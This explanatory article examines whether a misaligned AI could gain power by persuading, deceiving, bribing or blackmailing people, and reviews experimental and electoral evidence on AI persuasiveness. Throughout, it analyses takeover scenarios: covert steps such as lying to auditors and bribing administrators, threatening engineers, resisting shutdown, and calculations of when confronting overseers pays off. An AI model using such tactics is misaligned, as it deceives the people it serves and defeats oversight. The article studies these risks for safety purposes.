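# How a misaligned AI could gain power by manipulating people, and the weaknesses in society it could exploit

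## What is the argument that AI could gain power by manipulating people?

AI safety researchers have discussed at length whether an advanced AI system could take power from humanity. Many of the scenarios they discuss depend on weapons, robots or cyberattacks. Another argument is that an AI system whose goals conflict with ours might instead get what it needs from people, by convincing some, deceiving others, and bribing or blackmailing a few. These people would then use the money, authority and access they already have to help it. According to this argument, people and institutions have weaknesses that such a system could exploit, some of which are hard to foresee or notice.

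The argument concerns AI systems that manipulate people for their own ends. Propaganda and fraud that people carry out with AI tools are a separate problem, although they offer evidence about what works on people. Experts disagree about the wider danger of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others expect AI systems never to have the necessary abilities, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour first.

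### Misaligned AI and the usefulness of influence

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. "Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply feelings or awareness. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that it keeps choosing moves that lead to a win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat.

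AI systems usually acquire unwanted goals during training. Developers reward some behaviour, and what the system learns can differ from what they meant. Sometimes the reward is a poor stand-in for the intended goal, which is called goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing the people who graded their answers, but the systems did not give correct answers more often. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal) to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

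An AI could seek power even if its original goal doesn't sound like a motive for doing so, because power can be an instrumental goal, meaning a subgoal that helps to accomplish some further goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge as instrumental goals whatever the initial goal is, since a system achieves very little if it is switched off or lacks resources.

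Suppose that an AI agent runs a company's customer service and, because of a flaw in training, pursues high satisfaction scores instead of satisfied customers. Managers could lower the agent's future scores by changing how they calculate them, cutting its computing budget or switching to a rival product. An agent able to foresee this would have a reason to seek influence over the managers. Agents with other goals, such as proving theorems or selling shoes, would have a similar reason.

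An AI system's incentive to manipulate people depends on how easily it can influence them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) points out that a system whose outputs barely affect people has little to gain from trying to change them, but one that can influence people easily will often have an incentive to do so, because its rewards tend to depend on what people do. One of the paper's examples is a recommender system, the software that picks which videos or posts to show, which could raise engagement by making its users more predictable. A system with such an incentive may still not act on it, since its other goals may outweigh the benefit.

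### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and inducement

Influence includes four ways of changing what people believe or do. Imagine an agent that needs an engineer to give it access to more servers. Persuasion means offering reasons that a person can inspect and reject. The agent might show the engineer accurate measurements of how long jobs wait for a free machine. Manipulation means deceiving people or exploiting their emotions, biases or dependence. The agent might write that a manager has approved the request when no manager has seen it. Coercion means getting compliance by threats, including blackmail. The agent might threaten to forward the engineer's private messages to a spouse, which still counts as influence without force because the threat is exposure, not violence. Inducement means getting compliance by offering a benefit, including a bribe. The agent might offer the engineer money.

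The agent ends up with the same servers in all four cases, so the argument has to cover honest persuasion too. Good reasons can still lead to bad results, as in an example from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). Someone takes sound advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. An AI system that chose which true facts to mention could likewise leave a listener unaware of a fact that matters.

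Researchers define these terms differently, which affects how to read the evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues divide influence into coercion, exploitation (unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion, which they split into rational and manipulative kinds. They note that some writers use "persuasion" for every form of influence, including force and threats, while others reserve it for appeals to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion that subverts a person's reasoning. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, an article for the AI company Google DeepMind, King (2026) illustrates the difference by comparing an AI model that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a harmful choice.

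*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives "persuasion and manipulation" a single definition that counts a significant shift in opinion as success. A high score on such a test cannot show whether the system persuaded people with good arguments or manipulated them.

The boundary is also hard to draw in principle. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) calls separating manipulation from persuasion, coercion and physical force important and difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that writers typically distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, but this leaves open whether everything in between counts as manipulation. Real conversations also mix manipulation with rational persuasion. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame the client's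 body in the same session.

### The six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) used six numbered premises to state the broader argument that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The premises below set out the narrower argument about influence in the same way.

1. A capable AI system has goals that people would reject.
2. People hold what the system needs to reach those goals.
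3. Influence is safer for the system than force.
4. The system has means that can steer people and institutions.
5. People do not notice the steering and correct it in time.
6. The influence accumulates into something hard to reverse.

If all six hold, a misaligned AI could gain lasting power over people without using or threatening force.

What people "hold" in premise 2 includes physical things. Bengio and colleagues observe that until robots are as dexterous and commonplace as humans, a rogue AI would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware. It also includes permissions, such as an official's signature or an administrator's password. Premise 3 requires only that force would be riskier than influence. Influence is still risky, since a person whom the system approaches may refuse and tell others.

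The "means" in premise 4 cover all four kinds of influence. They could include superhuman persuasion, the ability to influence people clearly better than the most gifted humans across several settings, but the premise does not require it. The system also does not have to reach everyone. Bengio and colleagues argue that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, it is enough to influence the leaders, who in turn influence those below them. Such a hierarchy is an example of an institutional weakness, a feature of how a society decides, checks or trusts that lets an outsider steer it without breaking its rules.

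Premise 5 holds if people never detect the steering, or if they detect it but cannot agree on a response. "In time" means before people are disempowered, the outcome in premise 6. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to shape their own lives or society. Before then, an AI could use the influence it has to gain more. Bengio and colleagues, for example, imagine an AI system that nudges politics towards more data centres and less regulation of AI, both of which would add to its power.

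Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 are empirical. Researchers can study what goals training produces, what AI systems depend on people for, how much those systems influence opinions and decisions, and how often people detect the manipulation. However, the evidence comes from existing systems, and the argument concerns systems that may be considerably more capable. Premise 3 rests mostly on strategic reasoning about drawbacks and risks, which draws on some facts. Premise 6 is also empirical, but it is a forecast, so researchers can compare it with historical cases but can't use them to test it.

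Experiments often provide evidence about one premise but not another. King distinguishes efficacy, whether an AI system succeeds in changing minds, from propensity, how often it tries to use manipulative tactics. A model could be very good at manipulation but rarely attempt it. Efficacy is evidence for premise 4, while propensity is relevant to premises 1 and 3 because it concerns what a system is inclined to do.

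The argument fails if any of its six premises is false, which limits how confident anyone can be in its conclusion. The probability that all six are true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of each later premise, given that the earlier ones are true. If each of these probabilities is 90%, the product is about 53%. At 80% each it is about 26%, and at 50% each it is less than 2%.

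These figures are only arithmetic, and they depend on estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Premises 4 and 5, for example, are related, because a system skilled enough to steer people is probably also good at concealing that it does so. Estimating each premise in isolation and multiplying the results could easily give too low a number. Even if one of the premises were false, misaligned AI would not be harmless, since it could still gain power through hacking or weapons.

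The argument concerns what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls active loss of control. In passive loss of control, broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely too heavily on AI for decisions. This can happen without any AI system pursuing a goal.

### How the idea developed

Founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener already worried about losing control of machines. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, claimed that an AI more intelligent than humans could talk its way out of confinement through a text-only terminal. He tested the claim in two role-played conversations and called the results anecdotal.

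In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world: social manipulation, intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises the uses of social manipulation as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging desired courses of action.

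His takeover scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly able to help improve itself. In the second, the system takes over most of that work and its abilities climb steeply. In the third, covert preparation, it forms a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative, and escapes human control if it has to. Social manipulation happens mainly in this phase. The system might persuade its gatekeepers to give it an internet connection, or recruit people to act for it in the physical world. In the fourth, overt implementation, it no longer needs secrecy and may kill humans at the outset to remove opposition.

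In that scenario, the AI uses influence mostly to reach a position from which force will work. Bostrom allowed that a system might instead gain power by hijacking political processes or biasing flows of information, but he thought this route might be unnecessarily slow. He mentioned it only in passing, but in the six-premise argument it is the main route. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, an early critic, doubted the more basic claim that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

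*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) begins with systems already in use. It defines AI persuasion as any process in which an AI system changes what its users believe, and deliberately leaves out intent. One of its cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing whether the language model LaMDA used discriminatory language and came to believe that it was sentient, though nobody at Google had meant it to convince him of this. Another is Xiaoice, a companion chatbot whose designers optimised it for long conversations. It averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

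The paper gives reasons to expect AI to become more persuasive than humans, and reasons to doubt it. An AI system can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, it does not tire, and it has no reputation to protect in the way a person does. But it has no body language or first-hand experience to help it earn trust, and many people distrust new technology. Burtell and Woodside also leave open whether people conform to a machine's views in private conversation as they do to the views of people around them.

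They argued that if machines came to hold most of society's persuasive power, human beliefs could become highly correlated with those of the machines, and might drift towards whatever the machines' incentives favoured, such as beliefs that make people more predictable or more profitable as consumers. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid AI systems that state obvious falsehoods, but not necessarily to avoid systems that persuade. On this view, persuasion could erode human control without a covert phase or a plan. Something like premise 6 could come about without premise 1, through many commercial products that each influence people a little.

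## Why might a misaligned AI choose influence over force?

If a misaligned AI killed the people who make its chips and supply its electricity, or frightened them away from work, it would soon stop running. So premise 2 is currently true, at least of physical work. Forecasters disagree about how long that will last.

### What AI systems need people for

In June 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI could become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, together with factories, mines and robots, could keep growing their own population without human labour. If a plague killed everyone, these systems could still run the power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Cotra thinks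 such AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it will exist within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Lee points to delivery robots from the company Starship, which seemed to work very well six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. He doubts that robot hands are close to matching human ones, and says a robot that goes back to the factory every week for a new elbow motor would not pay for itself. Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their software, which is improving, than by their bodies. She also thinks that very intelligent systems might skip humanoid robots and design microscopic machines that copy themselves.

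They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but textbooks leave out. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

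The number of people an AI needs may matter more to the argument about influence than when it stops needing any. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, she says, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes very relevant to takeover scenarios. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this could become possible in theory a decade or more before robots can replace human workers, but he also thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

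Most of the tens of millions of people AI now depends on would keep doing their jobs for their usual pay, without knowing or caring what their work was used for. An AI would have to influence only the much smaller number who could switch it off, cut its budget or give it more access. Better robots would not automatically remove the need for these people's permission, since a data centre could still drop the AI as a customer and a bank could still freeze its account.

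An AI might also use influence to end its dependence on people. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure they need, perhaps in secret. She also thought it plausible that they could take control of the world and keep it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. In *Import AI 462*, Clark treats progress towards self-sufficiency as an implicit measure of how much bargaining power people are losing.

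### Why force is difficult

An AI that needs living workers could still try to seize power by force and make people work for it. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that advanced AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined if something pointed them towards that goal. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and he explicitly excludes subtle manipulation.

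Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that force would work. As a company commander in the US military, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, reconnaissance drones and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Its people operate most of its equipment themselves and keep it physically secure and offline. The military also replaces technology slowly. Until 2019, its nuclear command systems still relied on a type of floppy disk from the 1970s.

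Steckler describes three ways an AI might overcome a military: taking over existing weapons, building its own, or convincing the military not to fight. To do the last, it could threaten, extort or cajole leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. An AI that built its own weapons might also have to persuade people to manufacture them. Steckler considers all these scenarios improbable because many unlikely events would have to happen together. But most of the obstacles he describes in detail apply to the use of force. Keeping a helicopter offline protects it from hackers but does much less to protect its crew from a false report or its commander from blackmail.

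### One open bid or many covert steps

The choice also depends on what a system loses by waiting. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a fixed reward at each time step, while people have some chance of shutting it down permanently. The AI can stay under human control or confront people, for example by disabling the off-switch or using force. Confrontation carries a one-time penalty but ends the risk of shutdown. The AI's discount factor measures how much it values future rewards. At 0.99, a reward one step later counts for 99% as much as a reward now.

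If an AI has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step, staying under human control is worth about 50 units of reward to it. Confrontation is worth 99 units minus the reward lost in the conflict, so it is the better choice if that loss is less than about 49 units.

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If it succeeded only 30% of the time and failure left the AI with nothing, the same formula would give at most about 30 units, and the AI would do better to stay under control. The model also leaves out influence. If the AI could persuade its overseers to relax, and this cut the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, staying under control would be worth about 91 units, most of what a successful confrontation offers. That figure does not include the risk that someone discovers what the AI is doing.

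A second calculation, with invented numbers, includes that risk. One AI makes a single open bid for power that has a 30% chance of success. Another takes a series of covert steps, such as deceiving an auditor or bribing an administrator, and each step has a 5% chance of exposure. If exposure ends the attempt and the risks are independent, the second AI has a 60% chance of completing ten steps unexposed and an 8% chance of completing fifty. The covert plan has better odds than the open bid only if it takes 23 steps or fewer.

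If the risk of exposure is 1% per step, a covert plan with fifty steps has a 0.61 probability of going unexposed, and covert plans remain more likely to succeed than the open bid up to 119 steps. Exposure also might not end the attempt. A company that catches its agent lying might shut it down, or it might correct the instructions and carry on. If only half of all exposures end the attempt, a 5% risk of exposure per step is in effect a 2.5% risk of failure, and a plan with fifty steps succeeds with probability 0.28, almost as good as the open bid.

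Real steps would not be independent. If investigators discovered one step, they could trace earlier ones, which would make a long plan riskier than these figures suggest. However, an AI that had already won over the investigators would face less risk at each later step. The calculation also assumes that every step works unless it is exposed, but people often refuse requests without reporting them.

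Whether a misaligned AI would prefer influence therefore depends on its chance of being caught at each step and the consequences of being caught. Premise 3 is more plausible when the plan is short, monitoring is weak and overseers are lenient, and less plausible for a long campaign in which a single discovery leads to shutdown.

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that, unless success is nearly certain, an AI must consider its chance of success, how bad failure would be, and how well it could do without seeking power at all. Failure is worse after an open bid, because the bid shows everyone what the AI wants. With covert influence, an AI that stops partway through its plan may also keep the budget or access it has already gained.

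### How much power is enough

Takeover scenarios often assume that an AI will wait to act until it has a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* adds a lower level, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths.

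Influence matters more at the lower level because causing a catastrophe might take only one "crucial capability", whereas dominating the world might take superiority in almost everything. Sotala lists social manipulation as one such capability, alongside cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He notes that a person of ordinary intelligence who controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. An AI that could steer that person would not need to outthink the rest of humanity. Such a war would not by itself give the AI lasting power, so the example shows how dangerous influence could be but does not support premise 6.

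Sotala also describes an AI that is officially confined but has control in practice. It only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. Such an AI doesn't have to escape or break any rule. Its developers might also release it voluntarily, because of competitive pressure or because they trust it.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, makes influence central to the danger. The article, which the research organisation Forethought published in December 2026, sets out a case in five steps:

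1. AI systems are already within the human range at influencing people.
2. They can go well beyond the best humans, and are reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman influence would be crucial to many of the likeliest and earliest ways for AI to take over.
4. It could be catastrophic without a takeover, for example by spreading false beliefs or by entrenching preferences that people would have given up after better reflection.
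5. People should do significantly more to counter it.

Linch calls all this "persuasion", using the word broadly to include lying, selective use of true facts, and changing what people expect others to do, such as by convincing each general that all the others support a coup. The term excludes crude threats and crude payments. Superhuman persuasion would mean being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, and would not require anything like hypnosis.

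In a note added to the article, Linch says that most of the text predates a November 2026 METR report on how much AI was accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research, and leans towards treating a pause in AI development as the greater priority. *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests a reason why automated research might come first. Evolution has long rewarded humans for persuading one another and hardly at all for doing mathematics, so machines may overtake them more easily in mathematics and programming. The author is unsure, because language models are already somewhat persuasive.

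The order matters for step 3. If automated research comes first, the systems that are superhuman at influence may also be superhuman at hacking or designing weapons, so influence would be only one of several routes to power. But automating research does not automate power stations or chip factories. There would be a period between the two when AI systems could improve their own designs but still needed people for almost all physical work. This period might last a few years on Cotra's forecast, or decades on Lee's.

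### Bargains, rivals and short horizons

An AI that needs people could offer them a deal. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI that is stronger than humans and chooses whether to trade with them or steal from them. If people threaten to produce only what they need to live on, theft stops being profitable, and a patient AI has to pay in advance for the goods it would otherwise have stolen. But the threat relies on people recognising theft, and if an AI got the same goods by deception, people might not cut production.

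Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines when a deal can leave both people and an AI that does not care about them at all better off than they would be without each other. To illustrate Mohseni's condition with invented numbers, suppose that people need 30% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that this is also enough to sustain the labour and infrastructure the AI relies on. Under a deal, the AI could keep the other 70% and use it at full productivity. It would gain from the deal if it could reach only 40% of its full output without people, but would do better alone if it could reach 80%. People can also keep some leverage if they can do enough harm to the AI's interests.

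Even a deal that benefits both sides can fail. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that two standard causes of war are especially likely between AI and humans. One is poor information, because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure. The other is the difficulty of making binding promises. Mohseni explains that a side whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. These problems make an open bargain less attractive, but they do not specifically favour covert influence, since they could also lead to open conflict. An AI might also bargain and manipulate at the same time, for instance by bluffing about what it can do.

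Competition between AI systems weakens the case for patience. Sotala imagines two AIs that could each gain a decisive advantage with enough preparation. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act early, even with a slim chance of success, if waiting would reduce that chance further. In the invented example, if each step carried a further 5% chance that a rival acts first, the covert plan would beat the open bid only if it had at most 11 steps, down from 23. Competition therefore favours quick plans, which could involve either force or bribing one well-placed official.

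A system might also care too little about the future to plan. In Saklakov's model, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would not confront people even if confrontation carried no penalty. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has five minutes to fetch coffee and gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer. He expects developers to build systems with longer horizons, because customers will want them for tasks such as making money over a year, but he calls this part of the classic argument hazy and generally weak.

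Carlsmith also argues that training has a better chance of preventing a takeover when an AI has only a few ways to attempt one. If it could succeed only by lying to people, even a fairly imprecise aversion to lying might be enough to stop it. Short time horizons offer less protection against small-scale manipulation. An agent that cares only about the next hour has no use for a fifty-step plan, but it may still lie to a customer if that raises its satisfaction score within that hour.

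## How persuasive are AI systems in experiments and outside them?

Premise 4 is that a misaligned AI has means that can steer people and institutions, which researchers have tested mainly by studying conversation. When they pay people to chat with an AI by text, the AI now changes opinions more than expert human persuaders do. In elections and online influence campaigns, though, the effects of AI have been small or too small to detect. In almost all of the experiments, researchers instruct the model to persuade, so the results are evidence of how well models can persuade, not of how likely they are to try without being told to.

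### AI against expert persuaders

The clearest comparison with human experts comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised in November). It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Each participant chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured effects in percentage points on this scale, relative to people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

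Study 1 compared AI systems with ordinary people, with the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and with world championship debaters. The debaters chose their issues, did research in advance, practised on real participants for about an hour and a half, and could win bonuses of £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 6.0 points more than the debaters did.

In Study 2, debaters used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them. It did no better than the coached debaters.

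| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay in seconds | Effect relative to unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | less than 1 | – |
| Debaters (Study 1) | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters (Study 2) | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Constrained AI (Study 2) | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |

Competitive debating takes different skills from changing minds for a living, so Study 3 brought in 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations, and all of them received the issues a week in advance. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI systems moved them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

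In Study 4, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the same firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

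These averages can hide bigger changes in some people's opinions. Across the first two studies, the AI systems moved opinions by 13.9 points on average. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, a median of ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Study 4, participants received a second £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave.

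### Why the volume of information matters

The constrained AI was the same kind of system with the same instructions, but it lost its advantage when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person. This suggests the advantage came from how much it could write in the time available. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show how much each one mattered.

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends on how many claims a persuader makes that could be checked against evidence. An unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans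 and AI.

This part of the evidence is a correlation, and persuaders who make more claims may also differ in other ways. But the participants' ratings fit the explanation. Constraining the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood by only 6 or 7. Human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts were no more persuasive than the others.

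Making more claims might be more persuasive for several reasons. Each additional claim might persuade people a little more, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The data do not show which of these explanations is right.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

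Several of the same researchers had found the same pattern in a 2025 study in the journal *Science*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *How do AI models persuade?* The study tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and more than 700 political issues. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that conversations with the models shifted attitudes by around 10 points on average, and were 41 to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. Larger models were more persuasive, but post-training (further training that shapes how a finished model behaves) made more difference than size. Instructing a model to pack its answers with information also helped, while tailoring them to a person's attitudes and demographics did little. The think tank AEI notes that these findings go against decades of campaign practice,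 which relies heavily on fear, anger, hope and solidarity.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A developer who trains a model to persuade might therefore unintentionally get one that misleads people. An AI could plausibly learn manipulation this way, much like the systems in the first section that learned to convince their graders without giving better answers.

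### Voters, models and the earlier record

A study in *Nature* tested whether AI could change votes as well as views on policy. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, researchers randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. More than 2,000 Americans took part. According to *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, the chatbot that supported Kamala Harris won over one in 21 people who had not been supporting her, and the one that supported Donald Trump won over one in 35. Much of the change remained a month later. The Spokesman-Review printed an exchange in which a Trump supporter wrote that Harris "is starting to look really trustworthy".

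How persuasive AI is depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le, who tested 19,145 people in a study published in March 2026, found that Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Averaging across models can therefore mix strong persuaders with weak ones, which helps to explain why a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025, found no significant difference between language models and humans. Results varied widely between those studies, mostly because they used different models, different topics, and either conversations or single messages. AI has outperformed humans when newer models hold live conversations, the combination that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

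### Elections and influence operations

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for AI's influence on the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Some influence would be expected if AI systems persuade better than experts and any campaign can rent one. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, which they said weren't very effective. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

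A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10 to 20% of those kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more, so at most about one in 300 targeted voters had a conversation that long.

Other campaigns had similar trouble getting replies. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that an AI assistant supporting Chris Taylor, a candidate for the state's supreme court, texted more than 1.1 million voters and received replies from just over 10,000, or about 1%. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at a company that sells such chatbots put the response rate at 5 to 10%. The company had sent two and a half million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The company's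 two rates can both be right if it sent each person several texts.

Before AI, campaign texts raised voter turnout only slightly, according to research described in Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Campaigns still send them, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) profiles Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who was using chatbots even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

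Even a chatbot that persuades many of the people it talks to will win few votes if few people reply. Suppose a campaign texts a million people who do not support its candidate, 1.7% reply, and the chatbot wins over one in 21 of the people who reply, as the pro-Harris chatbot did in the *Nature* study. The campaign gains about 810 votes, or 0.08% of the people it texted. That could decide a very close race, but it is too small for a poll to detect.

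Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on groups in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT to produce propaganda. The first report covered five operations and rated each from one to six on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. None scored above two, so none had found a real audience. Many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, found hundreds of fake social media accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China, but Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind.

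The response rates are stronger evidence than the comparison with the polls, because they are direct measurements. Polls miss for many reasons, and an effect of a few tenths of a point would be undetectable within a four-point error. Most of the money also went on advertisements, which lack the back-and-forth that made AI persuasive in experiments. OpenAI's first report describes models that are now more than two years old, and it covers only operations that OpenAI caught. People were in charge in every case, so the failures may partly reflect their poor strategy.

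### Attention and trust

Tadepalli explains this by describing experiments as "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have agreed to have a long, detailed conversation in exchange for pay, and people willing to do this may not hold their views very strongly. The AI can write whole paragraphs, and participants treat it as a trustworthy source by default. A door-to-door canvasser, by contrast, first has to get people to listen.

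Simon likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, compared with getting someone's attention and, harder still, changing a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and about $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. An AI can produce arguments for almost nothing, but a campaign that uses one saves only a quarter to a half because it still has to pay to reach voters.

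Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They note that messages usually differ far more in how often people encounter them than in how persuasive they are, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. They are less sure that people will dismiss arguments once they know an AI wrote them, because studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and what the speaker stands to gain, and tend to reject surprising claims unless they have good reason to accept them. In his view, most propaganda and advertising fails, and much of what seems to succeed only tells people what they already wanted to hear. If he is right, a more capable AI would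 face the same defences that human persuaders do.

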